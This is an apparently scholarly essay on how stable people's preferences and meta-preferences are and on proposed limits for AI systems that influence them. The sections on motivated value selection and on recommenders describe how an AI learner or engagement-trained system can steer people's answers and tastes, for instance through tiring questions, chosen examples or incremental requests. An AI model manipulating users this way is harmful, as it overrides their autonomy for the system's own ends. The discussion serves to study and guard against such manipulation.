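Hall and colleagues found no reliable difference between how easily principles and issues could be reversed. They had expected principles to be easier to reverse, because an abstract statement leaves more room for exceptions. People had rated the principles about as strongly as the issues, so the similarity isn't due to weaker opinions about one of them.

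This is weak evidence at most against either side in the dispute, because with about 135 usable reversals in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is at least 12 points either way. Principles could be a good deal easier to reverse than opinions on issues, or slightly harder. Different people rated the principles and the issues, and nobody asked them again later. When the same three researchers and some colleagues later reversed political opinions in a similar way, roughly half of the initial shift was gone within a week. A shift in principles could fade faster or slower.

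Some participants may have misread a statement, or assumed they had misread it the first time. That would explain why they accepted the reversal, but it explains less well why they then argued for it. Independent raters who read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers, usually placed the speaker on the reversed side.

### Judging the same case again

Keswani and colleagues studied how much people's moral judgments change when nobody is trying to change them. They were interested in AI systems that learn from such judgments, because developers usually collect them only once. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight things about each patient, including how many years of life a transplant would add, how many children the patient supported and how much the patient used to drink.

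The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice. On average, people departed from their most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison.

Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their most common answer 34 to 38 percent of the time on average. The rate is below half because, with six to ten answers per comparison, one side usually comes up more often by luck. So on the most difficult comparisons, people were more than halfway to answering at random.

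People's answers were much steadier when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less steady when the facts conflicted, when people seemed to consider more of the facts, and when people took longer to decide. As with lotteries and wording, answers shifted most when the choice was close.

Keswani and colleagues also used each session's choices to estimate how much weight a person gave to each fact, then used these weights to predict the person's choices in new comparisons. The predictions from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the trend was weak. This doesn't show that people's rules change too, because the weights describe how someone chose, which may differ from how they wanted to choose. Sixty choices are also few for estimating eight weights, so careless answers alone would make the weights differ between sessions.

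Participants who finished all five sessions described how they made their decisions and ranked the facts by importance, but only once, at the end. If the researchers had asked for this in every session, they could have compared the stability of people's stated rules with that of their choices.

Some participants used fewer of the facts as the sessions went on. They may have become tired or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers should ask people for their reasons. Researchers could also ask participants whether they approve of having simplified their decisions, but the answer would be a meta-preference, and they wouldn't know how stable it is.

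### Firm attitudes and lasting values

Strong moral attitudes resist at least some of these influences. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that the order of dilemmas affects only judgments of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only right after a dilemma in which they find the action unacceptable. The boxcar experiments roughly fit this. In the larger study, order moved ratings of Switch by one point on a seven-point scale and ratings of Push by 0.3. The difference for Push is still reliable, so it is slightly too strong to say that order affects only judgments of normally acceptable actions.

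In the clipboard experiment, people who had agreed or disagreed strongly with a statement were more likely to notice its reversal. Politically active people noticed more reversals when the statements were about current issues than when they were about principles. But participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked the end of the scale, and those who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others.

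So the stability of a view seems to depend more on how firmly people hold it, and whether they have dealt with the question before, than on whether it is a principle or a particular judgment. Someone who has fought an addiction for years may have a very firm meta-preference about it, while someone who has never wondered whether their taste in music is good for them has no comparably firm meta-preference about music.

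Over longer periods, people's broad values seem fairly stable. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) finds that people do change in lasting ways as they move through life, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. It also finds that people's answers fluctuate substantially from year to year.

These findings are compatible. Suppose one person rates the importance of tradition at about 80 out of 100, another rates it at about 20, and both ratings vary by 10 points from year to year. The first person will always value tradition more. But if she would give up her career for her family's customs only when her rating is above 75, her decision will depend on the year she has to make it.

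Limited evidence also suggests that broad values last longer than narrow ones. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) suggests that deeply ingrained values about ends may be more stable than values about means. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a large study in which values shifted predictably with age, and detailed measures revealed far more about a person's stage of life than broad ones alone. A broad measure could stay nearly the same while its parts moved in different directions.

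But broad values aren't meta-preferences. Caring about family is a preference about how to live, and a person can have it for fifty years without considering whether they want to have it.

### Stable because it rules out so little

A broad wish can last because it is compatible with almost anything. Someone may take "be healthy" to mean playing football when he is twenty and taking his blood-pressure pills when he is sixty. At both ages he will say he wants to be healthy, and so will nearly everyone else. His answer is stable, but it does little to help him choose lunch, since he can always have a burger and go for a run tomorrow.

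A man who craves burgers would get more help from a specific wish, such as not wanting them at lunchtime, than from a general wish to be healthy, but the specific wish could change in more ways. He may drop it when he learns that one burger a week does little harm, or when he notices that his colleagues have stopped inviting him to lunch. Comparing a craving for a burger with the wish to be healthy will therefore make the meta-preference look stable almost automatically. A fairer comparison would be between the craving for a particular burger and the wish not to want that burger.

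Even a specific and perfectly stable meta-preference can favour different choices on different days, because the preference it judges can change in strength. In the weighted example, Ted's wish to be rid of the craving could always reduce its weight by 30 percent. If the craving rose from 5 to 6 after a bad day at work, its reduced weight would rise from 3.5 to 4.2. That is above the 4 he gives to his health, so the verdict would change from abstaining to smoking.

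Sometimes this is what a person would want. Pettigrew imagines liking lemon sorbet best at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. His wish for a pleasant taste stays the same all week, but it favours the sorbet on Monday and the chocolate on Friday, and neither choice is wrong.

An unchanging wish is harder to find behind larger changes. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions. Joining the police would probably make her value conformity much more, and the job would suit her new values slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

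One could say that Aneri has a single value that never changes, which is getting whatever she prefers. Pettigrew points out that this value can guide her choice of career even though what she will prefer depends on which career she chooses. For each career, we ask how far she would be getting what she prefers at each moment, judged by her preferences at that moment, and then we add up the results. By this method she should join the police.

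Pettigrew objects that this rule gives too little weight to what a person values now. Someone who followed it would accept any change in her other values, however drastic, as long as it made her easier to satisfy, so keeping this one value fixed would not protect the rest. She would have no objection to a recommender system that gave her cruder tastes and then reliably satisfied them.

### When the standard changes too

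Ashton and Franklin accept that some experiences change people's meta-preferences, and give chronic illness as an example. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative, because they change core parts of who a person is, including some of their central values. Pettigrew's examples in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) include becoming a parent, moving to a new country and falling in love.

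Pettigrew distinguishes these experiences from temptation. In his example of temptation, at one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on at all than spend thirty minutes there. By five past one he wants the full thirty minutes. After logging off, he again thinks five would have been best. His first-order preference has changed and changed back within half an hour.

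If he wished all along that he didn't want to stay, his meta-preference was more stable than his preference, as Ashton and Franklin would expect. But the wish may have lapsed too, and at ten past one he may have thought it silly to ration his pleasures. Researchers who surveyed people only before and after the temptation would find the same meta-preference both times, so they would need to ask while it lasts.

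A transformative experience can change both a person's preferences and her attitude towards them, and both changes can last. For a parent who becomes glad of her new preferences, Pettigrew says, asking which preferences she would rather have "merely pushes the problem back a step". She will answer differently before and after the child arrives. No one seems to have counted how often this happens, and other parents may not change their minds about which preferences they would rather have.

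Preferences and meta-preferences can also stay opposed while both change. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers not to have children but wishes he wanted them. If he became a parent, he would prefer being one but wish he didn't prefer it. His meta-preference would reverse completely, although both before and after he could truthfully say that he would like to be different.

A meta-preference can also disappear because the person has satisfied it. Giang, in another of Pettigrew's examples, values seriousness in everything but would like to care slightly more about frivolity. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, will gradually change him. If he does change, he will stop wishing to be more frivolous, just as Ted will stop wishing to lose his craving once he has lost it. A researcher who asked them again then might record two unstable meta-preferences,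 although neither man has changed his mind about what he wanted to become.

The hardest case is when acting on a standard changes it. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years, and it would be good enough by her present literary standards. But writing it would raise those standards, and the finished book wouldn't meet the new ones. She will therefore regret writing the novel if she writes it, and she will also regret not writing it if she doesn't, because her standards will have stayed the same.

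## Can a standard be protected from the influence it is meant to judge?

Cheragh would raise her literary standards just by writing her novel, without anyone trying to change them. Usually, though, other people are involved. Ted may never have considered whether he would rather resist pleasures or enjoy them without guilt, and until he does, he has no meta-preference that could settle the matter. If his doctor asks him about it or gives him something to read, he may form one, but the doctor's choice of questions and reading will have helped to produce it.

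A ban on influence would therefore leave many preferences underdefined, while allowing any influence would let a tobacco company create the attitudes that later excuse its conduct. Most proposed safeguards are meant to avoid both problems by specifying which Ted to consult: Ted before the influence, Ted after it, or an imaginary Ted who knows everything relevant.

### When the questioner prefers one answer

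A doctor who earns a commission from one clinic has an incentive to ask leading questions. A machine can have a similar incentive even if its designers only want it to learn what people value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this to the provisional values the machine has while it is learning, which can make some answers more convenient than others.

His example is a machine that doesn't know whether it should bake one cake or kill three people. The same numbers work for an assistant that thinks Ted is equally likely to want to quit smoking or to smoke in peace. Quitting is hard, so the assistant can achieve only 1 unit of it, but it can achieve 3 units of peaceful smoking. If it doesn't ask Ted, it will go for smoking, and the value it expects is

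0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Now suppose the assistant can already tell that Ted would say he wants to quit. Once he said so, it would value only quitting and would achieve 1, which is less than the 1.5 it achieves by not asking, so it does better not to ask. If quitting were the easy option, the assistant would do better by asking, and would even give up something to get the answer.

The assistant's mistake is to predict Ted's answer without believing it. Armstrong's remedy is a rule that must hold for every action the assistant could take:

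expected future probability that Ted wants to quit = present probability that he wants to quit

If the assistant is sure that Ted would say "quit", it must already be sure that he wants to, so it gains nothing by not asking. If it can't predict his answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it will ask. Armstrong adds that the rule must hold given any further fact, because otherwise the assistant could avoid answers such as "I want whichever is harder".

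This removes the assistant's motive to steer Ted, but only by restricting what it may learn from him. If he would say "quit" to one wording and "smoke" to another, no single probability can match both answers, so the assistant can't treat either answer as settling what he wants. That seems right, but the assistant still has to find out what he wants in some other way, and he may not have a preference yet.

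A capable machine that didn't follow the rule would have many ways to steer people's answers. Armstrong mentions asking people when they are tired and using words that they understand differently. The machine could also choose its examples. People react differently to pulling a lever and pushing a man, so a machine that expected to generalise from simple cases could present whichever case supported the principle that suited its goals.

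### Asking as little as possible

Another approach is to limit how much the questioner can influence the answer. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes using the judgments a person would make in response to a single short prompt, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on the television. The prompt has to be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week. The person doesn't have to reply, only to think about the matter and form a view.

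The prompts can raise new issues, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. Armstrong calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals because they go only one step beyond what the person has already thought about. Nobody could put every possible prompt to a real person, so Armstrong would have an AI estimate the reactions.

A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that could have gone the other way. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but not to be random.

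Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines someone putting a price on a small violin. The prices average about 5.5, but they depend on the time of day and on whether the description mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. We could use the average, or decide that the person's evening self represents them best, or that their liking for handmade things is a passing reaction that shouldn't count. Armstrong says the person's meta-preferences would be highly relevant to these decisions, but we would have to learn those by asking short questions too.

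In practice, he thinks, a questioner would get one or two answers before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the rest. A commenter, tailcalled, asked why the later answers should be the spoiled ones, since people usually think their opinions improve after thinking about a subject for longer. This objection is hard to answer. Ted's wish has a claim to overrule his craving partly because it would survive further honest thought, and a first reaction comes before any such thought.

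Short answers can also be wrong about the future. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will want oranges instead. The post treats this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. Repeated assessment would catch the mistake, but it would also give the questioner more chances to influence the person.

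There is also a loophole. If someone asks Ted whether he would want to believe a theory that convinced him, he will probably say yes straight away. This meta-preference is sensible and takes only one short question to bring out, but it seems to permit whatever a convincing theorist does next. An adviser could take Ted through a year of arguments about pleasure, each building on the last, and justify the result by citing his original answer.

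Armstrong would count a conditional meta-preference like this only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition. He would give it more weight if it fitted a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. This closes the loophole, but it also excludes a student's sincere wish for three years of philosophy to change her mind. Other conditional meta-preferences can be abused in a different way. Someone may want to keep believing in a cause whatever the evidence, unless most of their friends abandon it. An adviser could comply with that wish and still try to change the person's belief by persuading the friends to abandon the cause.

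### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

If the influence comes from a known source, such as a recommender system, the standard could be what the person would have wanted without it. Ashton and Franklin describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues in which the recommender chooses content to suit the preferences its user would have had if she had never used it. The recommender then has no incentive to change her, because it can't affect the preferences it has to satisfy.

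Carroll and colleagues let their recommender respond to a user's present preferences but penalise it for moving them too far from a baseline. They measure the distance by how much better her choices look by her present preferences than by the baseline ones:

D = sum over her choices of (value by present preferences − value by baseline preferences)

The two baselines are what she preferred at the start and what she would have come to prefer if the system had shown her random items. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how her tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and decide for herself what to watch. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, since they at least stop the system from choosing what she sees.

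They tested this on simulated users. The table compares two systems trained for long-term results, one on engagement alone and one with both baselines included. The numbers are the total values of the items users chose.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
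| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system with baselines got about 30 percent less engagement, but its users ended up with items they would also have valued before the system changed what they wanted.

The random baseline is not fully neutral. In the simulation, random recommendations also moved users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the systems trained on engagement. On a real service, the effect would also depend on the catalogue. If most of the videos were angry political ones, most of a random selection would be too.

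Comparing with a baseline also penalises changes that people want. Suppose a listener rates jazz at 2 out of 10 and wishes she liked it more. After six months with a music service, she rates it at 7. If she plays ten jazz tracks, D is 10 × (7 − 2) = 50. Another listener's rating of hateful songs also rises from 2 to 7, and she is ashamed of her new taste. If she plays ten of them, D is again 50. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Ashton and Franklin object that only the listeners' meta-preferences can distinguish the two cases.

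Without any influence, Ted would probably go on smoking, so an app that helped him quit would score badly against that baseline. According to *Constructive Alignment*, a later proposal by Carroll has a similar problem. The proposal approves only courses of action that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences being considered. Doing nothing always passes, and in realistic situations it may often be the only option that does.

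### Asking permission

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people beforehand. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could tell her and let her decide. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred she likes, such as musicals from the 1970s, and ask whether that is right. If she says no, it could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

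This respects people's preferences about how their preferences change, so the mushroom-hater could agree to good restaurants and refuse subliminal advertising. Some people do choose to restrict themselves in advance. In his 2017 reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden mentions a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users that offered a "panic button" to let them lock themselves out for a fixed time. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week this way. Sugden thinks people's use of such devices is better evidence of self-control problems than a survey question, and it seems to be better evidence of consent too.

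But film classifiers only have to know what is in a film, while a recommender would have to know how the film will affect a particular viewer and describe that effect without pushing her towards accepting or refusing. For changes as large as becoming a parent, she may not be able to imagine the result well enough to consent to it meaningfully.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could get permission by changing people's meta-preferences first, which is a worse problem. They don't know how easy this would be.

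A company might not need deception to lead someone to a preference she would now reject. Suppose a woman's preference for confiding in a chatbot over her friends stands at 20 out of 100, and she will accept any change of up to 10 points from wherever she is. If the chatbot's company asked to move her straight to 90, she would refuse. But if it asks to move her 10 points at a time, and she judges each request by her current preferences, it can get there in seven requests, all of which she approves. She could protect herself by ruling out anything more than 10 points from where she stands today. But then today's preferences would become another baseline from the past, and she couldn't move beyond that limit later, even for good reasons.

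### Asking afterwards

Sunstein and Thaler's test, that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves, works well when people already knew what they wanted before the nudge. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and means to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text message reminders. Luke is glad to get them, and he would have approved of them before the first one arrived.

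The test is harder to apply to Jonathan, who used to enjoy phoning friends while he drove. Some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. His approval counts for a good deal if the warnings taught him how dangerous it is, but if they only frightened him, it may be another effect of the fright. Sunstein recognizes this problem and cites the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

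When people would approve of more than one nudge, Sunstein suggests looking either directly at their welfare or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) develops the second option into a working presumption that regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Evidence about welfare can override the presumption. This makes it harder to justify an influence by the approval it produces, but it also makes the standard partly someone else's view of what makes a life go well.

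Sugden thinks the problem arises earlier, because Sunstein assumes that a nudge leaves people with a settled view. Thomas agrees to the operation while thinking of it as his doctor described it. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a medical website that describes it the other way, and wish he had refused. His judgment of what makes him better off depends on the description, so the doctor can't use it to choose which description to give.

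Even a settled view may not help with the largest decisions. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think welfare might decide such cases, although there are serious questions about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

An obvious repair is to ask both before and afterwards. This rules out the nudge towards adoption in the case of the parent who first valued a child-free life. But Pettigrew shows that it still approves some bad nudges. In one of his examples, a person values the two lives as follows:

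| When asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

This person always prefers being a parent, so a nudge towards adoption passes both times. But if they adopt, they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120.

To solve this, Pettigrew has the person judge each life by a weighted average of the values they would give it at different times. If the present self gets three times the weight of the future self, being a parent is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. That is less than 120, so the nudge fails, as it should.

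The same method has a surprising result for the original parent, who at first values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Parenthood is now worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. Pettigrew accepts that with these numbers the government may nudge this person to adopt, although his paper began by treating such a nudge as plainly wrong. With a weight of w for the future self, the nudge passes if

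8 × (1 − w) + 128 × w > 12, which means w > 1/30

So the future self needs only a little over 3 percent of the weight. An influence that makes people wildly enthusiastic will often pass, because the enthusiasm it produces counts in its favour. But Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and little weight to one they don't recognise themselves in.

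These weights express how someone wants their own preferences to count, and Pettigrew grants that many people have never set them. For those people, he would permit a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set the weights in its favour. He also argues for caution on grounds that don't depend on anyone's approval, because he thinks a government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power in the same way as one that puts party propaganda into schools.

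### Asking a better-informed self

We could consult an ideal Ted instead of the Ted of yesterday or tomorrow. Ideal Ted knows all the relevant facts and has thought carefully about them. Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts. Consulting ideal Ted is a good way to remove mistakes. If Ted would drop his preference for one brand of cigarettes on learning that it is no safer than the others, that preference shouldn't count for much.

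Facts alone may not be enough to choose between whole ways of life. David Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the ideal self would need to know what each life is like from the inside, and that living one life can stop a person from appreciating another. Someone who has tried many ways of life can't find out what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never known any alternative. Perhaps the ideal self could forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories together, but it isn't clear that anyone could absorb so many conflicting experiences at once and still judge well. The ideal self might also find an ordinary life so limited that it had no sympathy for the person living it.

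Connie Rosati (1995) raises a related doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. People take in information from a particular point of view, and their temperament and concerns make some things more vivid to them than others. A person who could fully appreciate every possible life might need a very different character. The real person could then reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should have any authority over her.

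The order of learning matters too. Suppose a woman's liking for a quiet life stands at 50 out of 100, and she will spend a month in a village and a month in a city. The village raises her liking by 20 points, unless it is already below 50, because then she is too restless to enjoy the place. The city lowers it by 20 points, unless it is already above 50, because then she notices only the noise.

- Village first: 50 → 70, and the city then leaves it at 70.
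- City first: 50 → 30, and the village then leaves it at 30.

She has both experiences in either order, and she makes no mistake about either place. An adviser who arranged her two visits could choose which result she ended up with. Averaging the results gives 50, where she began. We could instead accept only verdicts that every order supports, as with Ted's uncertain weights, but ten experiences have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

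*Models of preferences in distant situations* observes that what someone would want if they were poor might depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or one dubious investment had made them poor. So there may be no fact about what they would want if they were poor, only about what they would want if they became poor in a certain way.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks whether we could choose between different ways of idealising a person. These methods may give different results, and the person's present attitudes may not favour any one of them. Asking the ideal selves doesn't help, since each might recommend the process that produced it. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to decide for themselves what to care about and whom to trust, rather than leaving it to an ideal self.

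Somebody also has to decide which habits of thought to remove. Pettigrew imagines a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and cares so little about old age that he won't raise it to £200. An ideal version of him would pay more if heavy discounting of the future is irrational, but not if it is just one of his preferences. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality. This protects the worker from an official's theories, but not from an adviser who has already changed his idea of what is rational.

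The objection to purified preferences applies here too. According to *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, people who construct their preferences when they choose have no stable ranking to uncover. Information might still help them construct a better one, but whoever provides the information will help shape it.

### Rules for the influence itself

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the assumption that AI systems will change what people want, and proposes limits on how they do it. A system may try to improve someone's well-being only in ways that meet five conditions:

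- It doesn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals and values.
- The person doesn't regret the result at the end.
- It doesn't move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It doesn't make the person's relevant factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

The paper calls these conditions meta-preferences, but they are rules a designer chooses, and Ted might reject some of them. For example, a person torn between family and strangers may not want a machine to reduce that conflict.

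Combining conditions does catch cases that a single test would miss. The parent who came to approve of the nudge towards adoption has no regrets, but the nudge might still have moved their preferences too far. The paper measures this by a gap at each time t:

gap(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline

One limit applies to each gap and another to the total over time. Under the limit on the total, a lasting change uses up more of the allowance than a passing one. If someone's preference moves 10 points from the baseline, it uses up 10 points of the allowance if it returns after a month and 120 if it stays there for a year.

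The limit on each gap is supposed to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the distance. A system with a limit of 10 points could use all 10 on the first day. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to push someone 30 points up or down could have a gap of zero. Better formulas could probably fix both problems.

Choosing the baseline is harder. The paper suggests that a human tutor might be the baseline for an educational system. It acknowledges that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. It doesn't settle which baseline or limits to use, or how to measure preferences. Someone has to decide how much an app may change Ted, and the app might change his meta-preferences too.

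*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues including Ashton, Franklin and Carroll, argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those norms. We already judge doctors partly by the norms of their role. A doctor who refers patients to a clinic and hides the commission it pays her has done wrong, even if all her patients end up delighted with the clinic.

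Similar norms for an AI adviser might require it to disclose who pays it, to mention the best arguments on both sides and to stop when the user asks. They wouldn't determine whether Ted should have his cigarette. He could talk to an adviser that followed all of them and still come away with a new meta-preference. The people who negotiate the norms can be influenced too, since question wording and chatbots can both shift opinions about public policy. But to weaken the norms, an adviser would have to persuade many people, some of them with opposing interests and good reason to be suspicious, while it could weaken a standard that consists only of Ted's meta-preferences by persuading him alone.
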